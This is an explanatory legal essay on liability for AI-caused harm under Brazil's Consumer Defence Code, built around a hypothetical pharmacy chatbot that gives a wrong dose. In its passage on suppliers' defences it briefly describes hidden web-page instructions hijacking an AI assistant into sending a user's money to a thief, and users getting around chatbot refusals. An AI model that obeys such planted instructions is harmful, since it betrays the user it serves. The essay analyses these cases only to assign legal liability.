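# Liability for defective products and services under Brazil's consumer code, applied to harms caused by AI

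## The consumer code and whom it protects when AI causes harm

Brazil has no statute in force on liability for harm caused by AI systems, so people harmed by AI sue under existing law. Where there is a consumer relation, that includes the Consumer Defence Code (Código de Defesa do Consumidor, or CDC), Law 8.078 of 11 September 1990. The Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in 2024, but it was still stalled in the Chamber of Deputies in late November 2026, according to Leitão's *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026).

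The code covers most dealings between businesses and the people who buy from them, including advertising, contracts and credit. For AI harm the important part is a run of articles in the middle. Articles 12 to 17 deal with products and services that injure people, and articles 18 to 25 mostly with products and services that do not work as they should. The official wording is in Alece's *Código de Defesa do Consumidor* (2026), a reprint by the state legislature of Ceará. These rules are mandatory. Article 25 bans any contract clause that excludes or reduces the duty to compensate, so a line in a chatbot's terms of use disclaiming liability for its answers has no force against an individual consumer. (A warning about risks is another matter, because it can affect how much safety people may expect.)

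In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy offers its customers a chatbot. A Brazilian integrator, a firm that builds systems from other firms' components, built the chatbot on a foreign developer's language model. A customer asks how much of a medicine to take, the chatbot gives her the wrong dose, and she falls ill after taking it. Her treatment costs and lost income total R$60,000. Her moral damages, the Brazilian term for compensation for non-financial harm such as pain and distress, come to another R$40,000. Article 6 of the code gives consumers a right to compensation for both kinds of loss, so her claim is for R$100,000.

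### Two routes to compensation

Without the consumer code, the customer would depend on the Civil Code of 2002, the general law on private disputes. Under its ordinary rule, in article 927, whoever harms another through an unlawful act must repair the harm. This normally requires fault, so she would have to show that somebody was careless, for example that the pharmacy never tested the chatbot on dosage questions before launch, or that the integrator ignored complaints about wrong answers. She would struggle to find this out because it happened inside other people's companies.

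Under the exception in the sole paragraph of article 927, a defendant is liable without fault in cases that a statute specifies, and when the defendant's normal activity by its nature puts the rights of others at risk. Beraldo (2004) breaks this exception down into its elements in *A Responsabilidade civil no Parágrafo único do Art. 927 do código civil*.

It is hard to predict how that second possibility would apply to AI, though it might seem well suited to it. Nearly every business creates some risk, so the clause can't sensibly cover all of them, and a judge has to decide which activities are risky *by nature*. Using a language model to answer customers' questions seems to qualify if the questions are about medicine doses but not if they are about opening hours, which makes the activity hard to classify when the same chatbot handles both.

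A consumer avoids this argument because the consumer code is itself one of the statutes that impose liability without fault. Under articles 12 and 14, suppliers must compensate consumers for harm from defects whether or not anyone was careless. In *Inteligência artificial (IA) e danos ao consumidor*, Bessa and Nunes (2023) list damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two as the requirements for liability. They do not include the supplier's conduct, and they concede that the causal link is "not always easy" to prove. Strict liability thus spares the pharmacy's customer from having to show carelessness, but it leaves open what counts as a defect and who has to prove it.

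The code makes an exception for independent professionals, whose personal liability still depends on fault under article 14, paragraph 4. A doctor in private practice who follows a bad recommendation from a diagnostic system is personally liable only if relying on it was careless.

When liability depends on a state of mind, a consumer can lose a remedy because a machine made the mistake, as a 2019 Brazilian judgment illustrates. A bank had charged a consumer money the consumer did not owe. Article 42 of the code entitles consumers to double the overpayment unless the mistake was justifiable. According to Bessa and Nunes, the court of the Federal District refused the double refund because it required bad faith, which it reasoned could not be attributed to charges made by "electronic robots". Bessa, who is a judge on that court, and Nunes disagree. They argue that the bank is responsible for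 the machine's error because it chose the system and used it to carry out its service. They add that the double refund no longer depends on intent.

The case was about a penalty for overcharging, so it is not a precedent against claims under articles 12 and 14. But in any claim that depends on fault, a defendant could try a similar argument, that the error came from the software and no human was careless. That argument fails under strict liability, which does not require fault.

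Bessa and Nunes go further and treat AI in general as a legal instrument, comparable to a car, a knife or an insecticide. They base this partly on the claim that the AI of 2023 was "narrow", with each system built for specific tasks. That premise is outdated, since a single model now writes software, gives medical information and carries out tasks on the web. But their conclusion about the code doesn't depend on it, because Articles 12 and 14 attach liability to whoever supplies the product or service, however versatile or autonomous the technology is.

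Under article 7, the rights in the consumer code add to those in other legislation, so a consumer can also rely on the Civil Code. The definitions matter because somebody outside the consumer relation cannot rely on the consumer code.

### Consumers, suppliers, products and services

Article 2 defines a consumer as any natural or legal person who acquires *or uses* a product or service as its final recipient (*destinatário final*). The words "or uses" help in AI cases because the person talking to a system often did not pay for it, as with the pharmacy's customer, who used a chatbot she had not bought.

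Article 3 defines a supplier very broadly, covering people and companies, public or private, Brazilian or foreign, whose activity is to produce, assemble, create, import, distribute or sell products, or to provide services. The pharmacy and the integrator easily fit this definition. The developer fits too, on the wording at least, because it creates something for the market and being foreign does not exclude it. Whether it owes this particular customer anything depends on the supply chain.

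The code, as reprinted by Alece, defines a product as any good, "movable or immovable, material or immaterial". Its drafters did not have language models in mind in 1990, but "immaterial" clearly covers software. A navigation program installed on a driver's phone can be a product in its own right, while the software inside a car is part of the car.

The code defines a service as any activity supplied in the consumer market for remuneration. It expressly includes banking, credit and insurance, so it can apply to an automated loan decision. It excludes activities that arise from an employment relationship, so a warehouse worker harmed because the employer's software sets dangerous shifts must base any claim against the employer on other law.

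The pharmacy's chatbot runs on someone else's computers and gives the customer only an answer, so it looks more like a service than a product, though this is debatable. Liability is strict either way, but the classification has some effect on who is liable. Article 12, on products, covers only the manufacturer, producer, builder and importer, while article 14, on services, covers service suppliers generally.

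### Chatbots that cost the user nothing

The words "for remuneration" do not necessarily exclude people who relied on a free chatbot from the code's protection. In 2012, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for federal law other than the constitution, held in Special Appeal 1.316.921 that a free internet service can still create a consumer relation, because "remuneration" includes what the supplier gains indirectly. The case was a dispute between Google and the television presenter Xuxa Meneghel over search results. Google won on other grounds, which shows that a supplier can come under the code without being liable under it.

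That reasoning concerned a search engine, but it carries over to chatbots without much difficulty. A company that shows advertisements beside its chatbot's answers earns money from the people who read them. A free version that draws users towards a paid subscription also serves a commercial purpose. The pharmacy offers its chatbot's advice for free in the hope of selling medicine.

The difficult case is somebody who publishes a model for free and gains nothing from it, even indirectly. If the model is a service, the claim probably fails for lack of remuneration. If it is a product, the claim arguably survives, because the definition of a product doesn't require remuneration. But the person would still have to be a supplier, which requires a business activity, and a hobbyist who uploads a model once is hardly carrying on one.

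### When a business is the consumer

Article 2 includes legal persons, so a company can be a consumer, but only if it is the "final recipient" of the product or service. The STJ starts from a narrow reading of that phrase, under which a business that buys something to use in producing or selling its own goods and services is an intermediate buyer, not a consumer. The court has relaxed this reading for businesses that show they are vulnerable in relation to the supplier, for instance because they lack the technical knowledge to judge what they are buying. Special Appeal 1.195.642, also from 2012, sets out this approach, which Brazilian lawyers call "deepened finalism".

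The pharmacy bought the chatbot to serve its customers, so on the narrow reading it is not a consumer when it complains to the integrator. A small neighbourhood pharmacy that could not evaluate a language model might successfully plead vulnerability. A national chain with its own software department would find that harder. The sick customer is a consumer whether or not the pharmacy is.

### People who bought and used nothing

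AI systems can also hurt people who had no dealings with them. Article 17 covers these people by treating all victims of the event as consumers for the purposes of the rules on injury. Bessa and Nunes give the example of a car with AI that crashes and injures other people as well as its driver. A pedestrian injured in such a crash has the same strict liability claim as the owner, even without a contract or purchase. If the pharmacy's customer had been asking on behalf of her elderly father, and he had taken the wrong dose, he could claim too.

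The extension to bystanders applies only to the section of the code on injuries, articles 12 to 17. So a bystander can recover for a broken leg but can't demand that the manufacturer repair or replace the car.

It is less clear whether "victims of the event" includes people harmed by false statements. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells its users that a named person has a criminal record. The service has plainly harmed her, though she never used it. Article 17 would seem to cover her if the false statement is a safety defect in the service, but a defendant would dispute that it is one.

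### Defects that injure and products that disappoint

Under the code, an unsafe product or service has a defect, and articles 12 to 17 apply. A product or service that is unfit for its purpose, worth less than it should be or different from its advertising has a non-conformity (*vício*), and the rules from article 18 onwards apply.

Bessa and Nunes illustrate non-conformity with a television whose maker advertises that it understands speech and learns from its owner. The television doesn't recognise the owner's voice, carries out the wrong commands and learns nothing. Nobody is hurt, but the buyer hasn't received what the maker advertised. If the supplier fails to fix the fault within 30 days, the buyer may choose between a replacement, a refund and a price reduction. For services, article 20 provides for repeat performance instead of replacement.

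If, for example, the AI in a voice assistant that controls a house makes an error and starts a fire in one of the rooms, that is a defect, and the supplier owes compensation for what the fire destroyed. Injury therefore includes damage to property. The pharmacy's chatbot also counts as defective. If it had merely failed to understand the question, the customer could have complained of poor service but would have had no R$100,000 claim.

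The distinction greatly affects how long people have to act. Under article 26, the right to complain about an obvious non-conformity lapses after 30 days for non-durable products and services and 90 days for durable ones. If the fault is hidden, time runs from when it becomes evident. For injury, article 27 allows five years. Both articles can apply to the same device. In an example from Bessa and Nunes, the owner of the faulty voice assistant returns it and spends R$100 on having it disconnected from the other appliances. That expense is part of the non-conformity, so the 90-day limit applies. The loss from a fire goes well beyond the fault itself, so the owner has five years to sue. Brazilian lawyers still disagree about losses that fall between the two.

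The five years start when the victim knows about both the damage and who caused it. The second condition could matter a lot with AI, because the company named on the screen often did not build the model. The pharmacy's customer knows at once that she is ill and that the pharmacy's chatbot gave her the dose. She may learn only much later, perhaps from the pharmacy's defence in court, that an integrator and a foreign developer were involved. She can argue from the wording of article 27 that the five years for suing those two companies began only then.

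## What counts as a defect in an AI system, and how it is proved

Under article 12, paragraph 1, of the consumer code, a product is defective when it does not offer the safety that people legitimately expect of it. Article 14, paragraph 1, sets nearly the same test for services. A judge considers all the relevant circumstances, including those the code lists. For a product, the code lists its presentation, the uses and risks that people reasonably expect of it, and when the supplier put it into circulation. For a service, the code lists how and when the supplier provided it, and the results and risks that people reasonably expect of it.

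The test depends on what consumers in general may expect, which can differ from what engineers can achieve. Sousa (2024) stresses this difference in *Responsabilidade Civil pelo Fato Imprevisível do Sistema de Inteligência Artificial*, a dissertation on unforeseeable behaviour by AI systems. Consumers who don't know about a product's dangers may legitimately expect more safety than the best technology of the day can deliver.

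Under paragraph 2 of each article, a product does not become defective merely because a better one has reached the market, nor does a service become defective merely because suppliers have adopted new techniques. If an integrator releases a chatbot that makes half as many mistakes about medicine doses as its predecessor, a customer can't prove that the predecessor was defective from that improvement alone.

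### False answers

How a chatbot is presented matters a great deal when it gives a false answer. A general writing assistant and a pharmacy's chatbot might give the same wrong dose, but the pharmacy puts its name on its chatbot and invites questions about medicines, so users may expect something close to what a pharmacist would tell them. The writing assistant's supplier has a little more room to argue that its product was not defective, but it should expect medical questions because so many people ask general chatbots about their health.

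Jurists disagree about whether the cause of the error matters. They all accept that a programming or training fault that injures someone is a defect. Sousa's example is a self-driving car that often turned left when the sky was a certain shade of purple, because its training in the Nevada desert had taught it a false connection between the two. The harder case is a system that works as its developers intended and still does harm. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so one can give a wrong drug dose even without a bug.

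According to Sousa, the jurists Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva see no defect in that case. Sousa disagrees, because a consumer who knows that a system can behave unpredictably still can't tell what it will do, when, or with what effect, so an injury during normal use defeats her legitimate expectation of safety. Sousa's view fits the code better. Article 12 makes the product's safety decisive, and a product can be unsafe even if its makers built exactly what they intended.

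### Missing and weak warnings

Articles 12 and 14 also make suppliers liable for harm caused by insufficient or inadequate information about use and risks. A system can therefore be defective solely because the supplier did not tell users about its limits. If a self-driving car's sensors fail in certain places and the supplier did not disclose this, a passenger who sends the car to one of those places and is injured as a result has a claim.

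Many chatbots display a warning that AI can make mistakes, but that probably isn't enough. Sousa borrows an example from the Portuguese jurist João Calvão da Silva, in which a manufacturer that warns against injecting a certain drug into a vein must also say that doing so can kill. A useful warning on the pharmacy's chatbot would tell the customer that the chatbot has no information about her weight or other medicines, that a wrong dose could poison her, and that she should confirm any dose with a pharmacist.

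Even a good warning may not excuse a defective design. Sousa argues that if harm results from a goal the developers gave the system, the design is defective whatever the consumer knew. He admits that this rule might make suppliers liable for every injury, because nearly everything an AI system does can be traced to some goal.

### Changes after an update

The code assumes that a supplier releases a product at a definite moment, but AI systems keep changing after release. When a chatbot runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier provides the service each time the chatbot replies. Under the service rule, it is therefore fairly clear that a judge should apply the expectations of the day of the reply, not those of the launch. For downloaded software, the sensible reading is that each update is a new release of whatever it changes.

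If a pharmacy's chatbot used to refuse questions about doses but answers them after an update, the judge should assess the updated version. The earlier refusals would count against the supplier, as evidence that safer behaviour was possible.

Quietly changing the terms of use would not solve the problem. One STJ ruling, in a collection compiled by the public prosecutors' office of Minas Gerais (MPMG, 2018), holds that a drug company cannot just amend the leaflet when its product has become more dangerous. Sousa cites the jurist Gabriela Buarque's view that an owner may also share the blame for harm if they failed to install a necessary update that would have prevented it.

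### Is a disclosed error rate a defect?

The pharmacy might tell customers that its chatbot gets one dosage answer in 1,000 wrong. If customers ask 50,000 dosage questions a year, about 50 of the answers will be wrong.

The pharmacy could rely on the STJ's *Recurso Especial nº 1.402.929* (2023), in which a patient developed Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe reaction, after taking Novalgina, a painkiller sold without prescription. The court accepted that the drug had caused the illness but found no defect, because the leaflet listed the reaction as a known risk. Brazilian jurists use the term "development gap" (*lacuna do desenvolvimento*) for a danger that science knows about but cannot remove, and their usual example is thrombosis from contraceptive pills. If a model's remaining errors are also known but unavoidable, a customer who knows about them can't expect perfection.

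The customer could reply by citing an STJ ruling on medical laboratories, which MPMG includes in another collection. The court held that a test's complexity and the possibility of varying results do not by themselves excuse a wrong diagnosis. The laboratory has to warn the patient that the result may be wrong and recommend further testing.

The customer has the stronger case here. A leaflet that names a reaction helps a patient recognise it and stop taking the drug, but an error rate doesn't help the customer spot a wrong answer, which looks just like a right one. The pharmacy would also struggle to show a development gap. Sousa, following the jurist Guilherme Reinig, accepts one only where no technical solution exists, even an expensive one, and the pharmacy could block dosage questions or pass them to a pharmacist.

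The result could be different for software that reads X-rays if nobody can eliminate its errors and the supplier tells doctors precisely which tumours it tends to miss.

### The supplier's defences

Once the victim has proved her part of the case, the supplier is liable unless it proves one of the defences in paragraph 3 of article 12 or 14.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market. A developer could use this defence if a thief copied its unreleased model and published it. The defence would not cover a public "beta", because offering an unfinished model to the public still puts it on the market. Article 14 contains no such defence for services, though a company that never provided the service can deny being its supplier.

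A supplier can also prove that there was no defect, but this is difficult for AI. Sousa argues that once the parties agree that a system behaved unpredictably, the supplier has to establish the real cause and show that it was not a programming fault. Developers often can't explain how a large model arrived at a particular answer, and good average test results don't prove that the answer was safe. The opacity of AI therefore hurts the supplier on this point, although it is usually described as a problem for victims.

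The remaining defence is that the consumer or a third party was *solely* at fault. It does not cover a user who misspells the name of a medicine, because suppliers should expect such mistakes. A user who spends an hour getting around a chatbot's refusals, and then acts on its answer, may well be solely at fault. But if her first attempt got past the safeguards, the supplier contributed to the harm and the defence fails, though her own fault might still reduce her compensation.

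Third parties can also manipulate prompts, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the user's money to a thief. Brazilian courts hold the supplier liable for an event that belongs to the ordinary risks of its business (*fortuito interno*), but not for one that is foreign to the business (*fortuito externo*).

In *Apelação Cível 0733845-30.2025.8.07.0003* (2026), the Federal District's court of appeal (TJDFT) considered whether a communication service was defective in a fraud that did not involve AI. A man made large payments after receiving WhatsApp messages from someone posing as his lawyer. He sued Facebook's Brazilian company and the telephone operator. The court rejected his claim on 16 July 2026, holding that a communication service is not defective just because criminals use it. It quoted a May 2026 ruling on a similar fraud, in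 which the judges stressed that the fraudster had not exploited any technical weakness in WhatsApp and could equally have used text messages or email.

This reasoning would protect a company whose chatbot a fraudster uses to write a convincing letter. It would help the supplier of the hijacked assistant much less, because in that case the thief exploited a technical weakness. The hijacking is closer to a burglary of safe-deposit boxes, which the STJ treats as an internal risk of banking, according to MPMG's collection.

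### Dangers that nobody could have known about

The code does not mention development risk, and jurists have argued about the omission for more than 30 years. James Marins argued in 1993 that suppliers are not liable for dangers that nobody could have known of when the product was released. He relied on the time-of-release criterion and on article 10, which bans products that the supplier "knows or should know" to be highly dangerous. He reasoned that consumers could not legitimately expect protection from an unknowable danger.

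Most Brazilian jurists take the opposite view, as does Sousa. The code's drafters used the European product liability directive of 1985 as their main model but left out its express defence for defects that the science of the day could not reveal. Sousa adds that article 10 governs how suppliers must behave, whereas article 12's definition of a defect depends on what consumers expect. Reinig favours liability but raises a serious practical objection, that insurers can't price an unknown danger and a single supplier may be unable to pay for harm on a large scale.

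In Special Appeal 1.774.372, the STJ considered the case of a woman who took the drug Sifrol for Parkinson's disease, developed a compulsion to gamble and lost everything she had built up. The appeal court of Rio Grande do Sul held the manufacturer liable in 2017, and the STJ's Third Panel upheld its liability on 5 May 2020. The leaflet had warned that this was a new medicine that might cause unknown and unpredictable reactions, but according to Sousa, the court did not accept this as adequate information.

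*“Caso SIFROL” e riscos do desenvolvimento* (2021), a commentary on the ruling, discusses it as a development-risk case, which is only partly right. In the passage Sousa quotes, the court reasoned that *even if* this were a development risk, the defect would have existed since the drug's conception and would fall within the manufacturer's own business risks. The court also upheld liability on the separate ground that the manufacturer had failed to inform patients. This was one panel's decision about a drug, and it does not bind a court hearing a case about AI.

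An AI supplier has a poor defence if it argues that nobody could have predicted the system's behaviour. If the behaviour really was unknowable, it is a development risk, and under the Sifrol reasoning the supplier is liable. Some jurists doubt that such behaviour is unknowable. Sousa quotes Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, who argues that a company releasing software that learns by itself can foresee that it will do something unforeseen. On that view, the supplier cannot argue development risk. It would have a better defence if it showed that it knew of the specific danger, could not remove it and described it clearly to consumers, as in the Novalgina case.

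### Who has to prove what

The victim must first prove that she suffered harm and that the product or service caused it. Medical records and a copy of the conversation with a chatbot may be enough.

Under paragraph 3 of articles 12 and 14 of the consumer code, the supplier must prove that no defect existed, so the injured person doesn't have to prove the defect. Because the statute itself reverses the burden of proof, no court order is needed.

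On all other points, article 6, VIII allows a judge to reverse the burden of proof in the consumer's favour if her allegation is plausible or if she is at a disadvantage in proving it (*hipossuficiente*). This could cover what the chatbot replied or which version was running, facts that may appear only in the supplier's records. The reversal requires a judge's order. In Special Appeal 802.832 (2011), the STJ held that judges should preferably give this order before the parties produce their evidence, so that the supplier has a fair chance to respond.

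Certainty about the cause is not always necessary. In Special Appeal 2.145.132, decided on 18 February 2025, the STJ accepted a causal link because it was more likely than not, even though the expert report was inconclusive. The case did not involve AI, but the same approach would suit many cases that do.

### Algorithmic causation

These rules work best when one answer leads to one injury. In *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, Mulholland (2026) argues that the link between AI and harm is often less direct. A recommendation system may radicalise a user through thousands of individually harmless suggestions. She also discusses a US lawsuit in which parents blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide. A court would have to decide how far the chatbot's replies caused him to act.

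Mulholland proposes "algorithmic causation", a concept she describes as still under construction. A court would consider how likely such a system is to produce that kind of harm, whether the risk was foreseeable, and how much each company contributed, instead of reconstructing how the system produced a particular result. She combines this with presumed causation. The victim would prove the harm and show that the defendant's activity created an unreasonable risk of it. The court would then presume that the activity caused the harm if the harm was typical of that risk.

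Suppose an AI system advises 1,000 people with chest pain to wait, and 30 of them suffer heart damage, when only 10 would have done so without the advice. The system accounts for 20 of the 30 injuries, so it is probably the cause of any one victim's injury, and a court that accepts the more likely explanation can find for her without Mulholland's presumption. If only 15 people are injured, the system accounts for 5 of the injuries. Each victim's injury would then probably have happened anyway, so she would lose under ordinary proof but might win under the presumption.

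Mulholland also considers statistical proof promising for generative AI, which itself works by statistics. This is less persuasive, because how a model chooses words has no bearing on how well statistics can show that its advice caused a heart attack.

Other jurists think the existing law is enough. Tepedino and da Guia Silva, whom Mulholland quotes, argue that new questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions. Bessa and Nunes reach the same conclusion about the consumer code, and Sousa finds Brazilian law generally satisfactory for unforeseeable AI behaviour. Their view is well founded when someone relied on a false answer and fell ill, because the law already presumes the defect and a judge can make the rest easier to prove. But Mulholland has identified a real gap for harm that builds up slowly or shows only in statistics. She accepts that judges might fill part of it by drawing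 on ordinary experience, but victims could not count on that.

### Brazilian judgments on AI

Mulholland's 2026 article examines only one Brazilian judgment on AI, dated 31 October 2024. A professional announcer claimed that the retailers' association of a shopping centre had used his voice without permission in an advertising campaign made with Microsoft Azure. The trial judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that proof the voice was AI-generated was enough to clear the association.

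The São Paulo court of appeal disagreed in civil appeal 1119021-41.2023.8.26.0100. It held that generative systems build on existing human expression, and that using a commercial AI tool does not relieve the user of the duty of care. It annulled the judgment and sent the case back for an expert to compare the voices, so it did not decide whether the announcer should receive compensation.

According to Mulholland, the court relied on general ideas about the duty of care, not on the consumer code, so the judgment doesn't clarify what counts as a defect under articles 12 and 14. The case does illustrate a problem of proof. An expert can say whether two voices sound alike, but the announcer would find it almost impossible to show that the model was trained on recordings of him.

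One article can't show how many other judgments exist. The rulings of 2025 and 2026 on causation and WhatsApp fraud are relevant only by analogy, because neither concerned harm from an AI system. Some disputes over automated services end before they reach a judge. *Atendimento por IA vira labirinto para o consumidor* (Ramos, 2026) describes a dentist whose internet provider cut her off although she had paid her bill. Its automated channels gave her no way to prove payment. She complained to the company's ombudsman and on a government website, and the company restored her connection within 24 hours of a call from a human employee.

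### The pharmacy's chatbot under the test

The pharmacy's customer begins with her medical records and a copy of the conversation. Together they should show that she fell ill, that the chatbot gave her the wrong dose and that this dose can cause her illness. If she didn't keep a copy, she can ask the judge to reverse the burden of proof under article 6, VIII, since the pharmacy or its integrator controls the chat records.

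The pharmacy then has to prove that the service was not defective. It offered the chatbot to its customers under its own name, and a question about dosage is about the most predictable one they could ask. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would do little to help its defense. Arguing that the error was unforeseeable would not help much either, because language models are well known to give wrong answers.

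The pharmacy's best chance is to rely on what happened in this particular conversation. If the chatbot gave the correct dose and the customer misread it, the pharmacy should win, because the service was safe and the mistake was hers alone. The case is closer if the chatbot clearly told her to speak to the pharmacist before taking anything and she ignored this. A judge could reasonably ask why the chatbot stated a dose at all if it was not safe to follow.

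## Who pays along the AI supply chain

The pharmacy's customer could sue the pharmacy, the integrator, the foreign developer and perhaps the cloud company whose computers run the chatbot. Which of them owe her the R$100,000 depends partly on whether the chatbot is a product or a service.

### Makers and sellers of products

Article 12 of *Lei nº 8.078, de 11 de setembro de 1990* (Presidência da República, 1990) makes a product's manufacturer, producer, builder and importer liable, and expressly includes foreign makers. Under article 13, a seller is liable for an injury only if nobody can identify the maker or importer, if the product doesn't clearly identify them, or if the seller stored perishable goods badly.

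A device retailer is unlikely to be liable when a voice assistant from a well-known maker starts a fire. It would clearly be liable if it had sold an unbranded device from an unknown factory. However, article 18 makes all suppliers jointly liable for non-conformity, so even a retailer that isn't liable for a fire may have to refund a voice assistant that can't understand any commands.

A company can also be liable for a product it did not make if the product carries its brand. FIEC, the industry federation of Ceará, describes an STJ ruling against a company that had outsourced the manufacture of a defective product. The company argued that it had no part in production, but the court held it liable as an "apparent supplier" because its prominent use of an international brand led consumers to believe that it made the product or vouched for its quality. The same reasoning would apply to a company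 that sells an AI assistant under its own name but runs it on another company's model.

### Services and joint liability

Article 14 makes "the supplier of services" liable. Courts extend this liability to other companies in the chain by combining the article with two general rules. Article 7, sole paragraph, makes everyone who shares in causing the harm jointly and severally liable, and article 25, paragraph 1, repeats this for compensation claims. The customer can demand the full R$100,000 from any liable company but can collect it only once.

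The closest precedent for the pharmacy is the STJ's *Recurso Especial nº 2067675* (2024), in which the teeth kept falling out of a patient's dental prosthesis. An expert traced the problem to the laboratory, which had left wax on the prosthesis and made the fixings badly. The dentist had done nothing wrong, so the clinic argued that it owed nothing. The court unanimously held the clinic strictly liable, jointly with the laboratory, and upheld an award of R$15,439.61 for financial loss and R$10,000 in moral damages. It endorsed the trial judge's reasoning that the laboratory was not an outside "third party", because the clinic had chosen it.

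The pharmacy is in the same position as the clinic. It chose the integrator, so it can't avoid liability by blaming the integrator, and it is clearly liable as deployer if the chatbot was defective. The integrator's liability is nearly as clear. The STJ held the laboratory strictly liable to the patient even though the laboratory dealt directly only with the clinic, and an integrator that deals only with the pharmacy is in much the same situation.

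### Is a foundation model a component?

The developer's liability is less clear. Under Article 25, paragraph 2, if a component or part incorporated into a product *or service* causes damage, its manufacturer, builder or importer is jointly liable with whoever incorporated it. This rule fits the developer and the integrator well if a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build on) is a component.

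In ordinary technical language, an AI model is a component. The Federal Council of Medicine (CFM, 2026), which regulates doctors, defines one in Resolution 2.454/2026 as a "computational component" of an AI system. That definition doesn't bind a court applying the consumer code, but it is some evidence of how Brazilian regulators understand the technology.

The developer's best reply is that its model was never incorporated into the integrator's product. A model looks like a part if the integrator downloads it and installs it in its own software. But many integrators send each question over the internet to the developer's computers and receive an answer. That looks more like buying a service, and paragraph 2 mentions only manufacturers, builders and importers.

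This argument might defeat the component rule, but the developer could still be liable under articles 14 and 7 for supplying part of a service. Idec (2024), a consumer association, told the Senate that the code's joint liability already covers developers of software and algorithms. Its reading is plausible, but the STJ rulings on supply chains discussed here concern other industries, so it is not clear that the developer is liable.

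The developer's liability depends more on causation than on the label. If the model generated the wrong dose itself, the developer contributed to the harm. If the integrator gave the model a table with the wrong doses and the model reproduced one accurately, the developer has a good defence on either route, because its model did not cause the error.

### Cloud hosts and app stores

The STJ does not hold every company in the chain liable. *STJ afirma que empresas sem relação funcional na relação de consumo não* (Braga and Silveira, 2025), a bulletin for Ceará's industry federation, describes a collective claim over adulterated milk. The lower courts had held a transport company liable because it belonged to the supply chain. The STJ's Fourth Panel reversed this because the company had only transported the milk, had no control over its quality and had not caused the adulteration. The panel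 held that joint liability still requires a causal link.

A cloud host that only rents out computers is unlikely to be liable, because its role resembles the milk transporter's. If the chatbot is a product, the host's argument is slightly stronger than the transporter's. The milk case concerned non-conformity, for which the code makes suppliers in general liable, whereas article 12 lists only makers and importers. The host could arguably be liable if its own failure causes the injury, for instance by mixing up two patients' records, or if it sells access to the model under its own brand.

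App stores are harder to classify. The STJ's *Comércio eletrônico cresce de forma exponencial e gera demandas no Judiciário* (2018), an overview of its cases on online commerce, distinguishes sites that only display offers from sites that take part in the sale. The court compared a site hosting advertisements to a shopping centre, which isn't liable for what its tenants sell. It also held that a search site was not a supplier when the buyer completed the purchase on the seller's own site. But it held that a payment company could be liable for goods that never arrived, and that a portal hosting a website could be liable for false advertisements on that website.

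A store that only links to a chatbot's website is unlikely to be liable. If the store takes payment for the chatbot and controls which versions users can install, a claimant can argue that it is liable if the chatbot is a service. If the chatbot is a product, the store can argue that it is only a seller and that article 13 therefore protects it when the maker is identified.

Travel cases show the same uncertainty. In 2014 the STJ's Third Panel held that an agency that had only sold tickets for a cancelled flight was not liable, noting that agencies are jointly liable when they sell travel packages. But in the case that reached the STJ as *Recurso Especial nº 2110584* (2024), a state appeal court had held the online agency Decolar jointly liable for a cancelled flight, reasoning that everyone in the supply chain is liable for the service.

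More recent decisions have gone against platforms. *Uber é responsável por item extraviado enviado pela plataforma, decide juiz* (Mori, 2026) reports that a judge held Uber liable for items lost in deliveries arranged through its app and ordered it to pay R$50,000 in collective moral damages. The Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for users' illegal posts in 2025 and settled the final wording on 17 June 2026, according to *STF confirma regras para responsabilizar big techs por conteúdo ilegal* (Richter, 2026). The Supreme Court's decision concerns illegal posts rather than defective apps, but the older rulings are now a less safe guide to how courts will treat intermediaries.

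### Doctors who rely on AI

The STJ's *Informativo de Jurisprudência n. 835* (2024) describes independent professionals as the only suppliers whose liability under the code depends on fault. Suppose an AI tool misses a tumour on an X-ray and the radiologist signs a report saying the patient is healthy. Under article 14, paragraph 4, the radiologist is personally liable only if a careful radiologist would have noticed the tumour or distrusted the tool.

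The medical council's resolution took effect on 26 August 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The resolution leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment with the physician. Doctors must use AI only as support, judge its recommendations against the patient's condition and the scientific evidence, and record its use in the patient's file. The law firm Machado Meyer's *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications* calls the council's authority over AI development and governance questionable, but that objection is weaker against rules on doctors' own conduct.

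Under the CFM resolution, doctors remain fully responsible for their medical acts as a matter of professional ethics, but the resolution can't override the statute and make them strictly liable in court. It also entitles doctors to protection from undue liability for failures attributable only to the AI, if they used it diligently. A judge could use the resolution as evidence of what a careful doctor does. A radiologist who accepted an AI tool's answer without looking at the X-ray would have little defence.

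A patient harmed by an AI tool's mistake can still sue the tool's supplier if the radiologist was careful. *O uso da inteligência artificial no diagnóstico de doenças* (Cardoso and Facchini Neto, 2023) calls this kind of mistake an "autonomous error" of the software. Based on the false-teeth case, a clinic that supplied the tool could be strictly liable along with the software company, even though its radiologist was not at fault.

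The analogy isn't perfect, because a doctor is supposed to check an AI recommendation in a way that a dentist doesn't check a laboratory's cleaning. The software company would argue that the final decision was the doctor's alone. That defence should fail if the tool's error contributed to the missed diagnosis, since it requires the third party, here the doctor, to be *solely* at fault. It should succeed if the tool marked the tumour correctly and the doctor ignored it.

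A clinic is also jointly liable for the carelessness of doctors linked to it. If the doctor is independent and the clinic did not contribute to the harm, the STJ holds only the doctor liable for their own technical mistakes.

### Foreign developers and exclusion clauses

A developer with no office in Brazil is still subject to the consumer code. Article 22 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets Brazilian courts hear claims by consumers who live in Brazil. In practice, though, the consumer may have to notify the developer abroad and then ask a foreign court to enforce the Brazilian judgment, which could cost more than a claim for R$100,000 is worth.

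The code usually makes the importer liable for defects in imported goods. A model that runs on computers abroad does not pass through customs, and it is unclear whether an integrator that buys access to it counts as an importer. The customer can sue the integrator anyway, so the question matters mainly when a Brazilian company merely resells a foreign chatbot.

A Brazilian subsidiary makes collection easier. Under article 28, paragraph 2, companies in the same group are liable if the consumer can't collect from the company that owes her. Paragraph 5 also lets a judge disregard the separation between a company and its owners when it obstructs compensation. Neither rule helps much if the whole group and all its assets are abroad.

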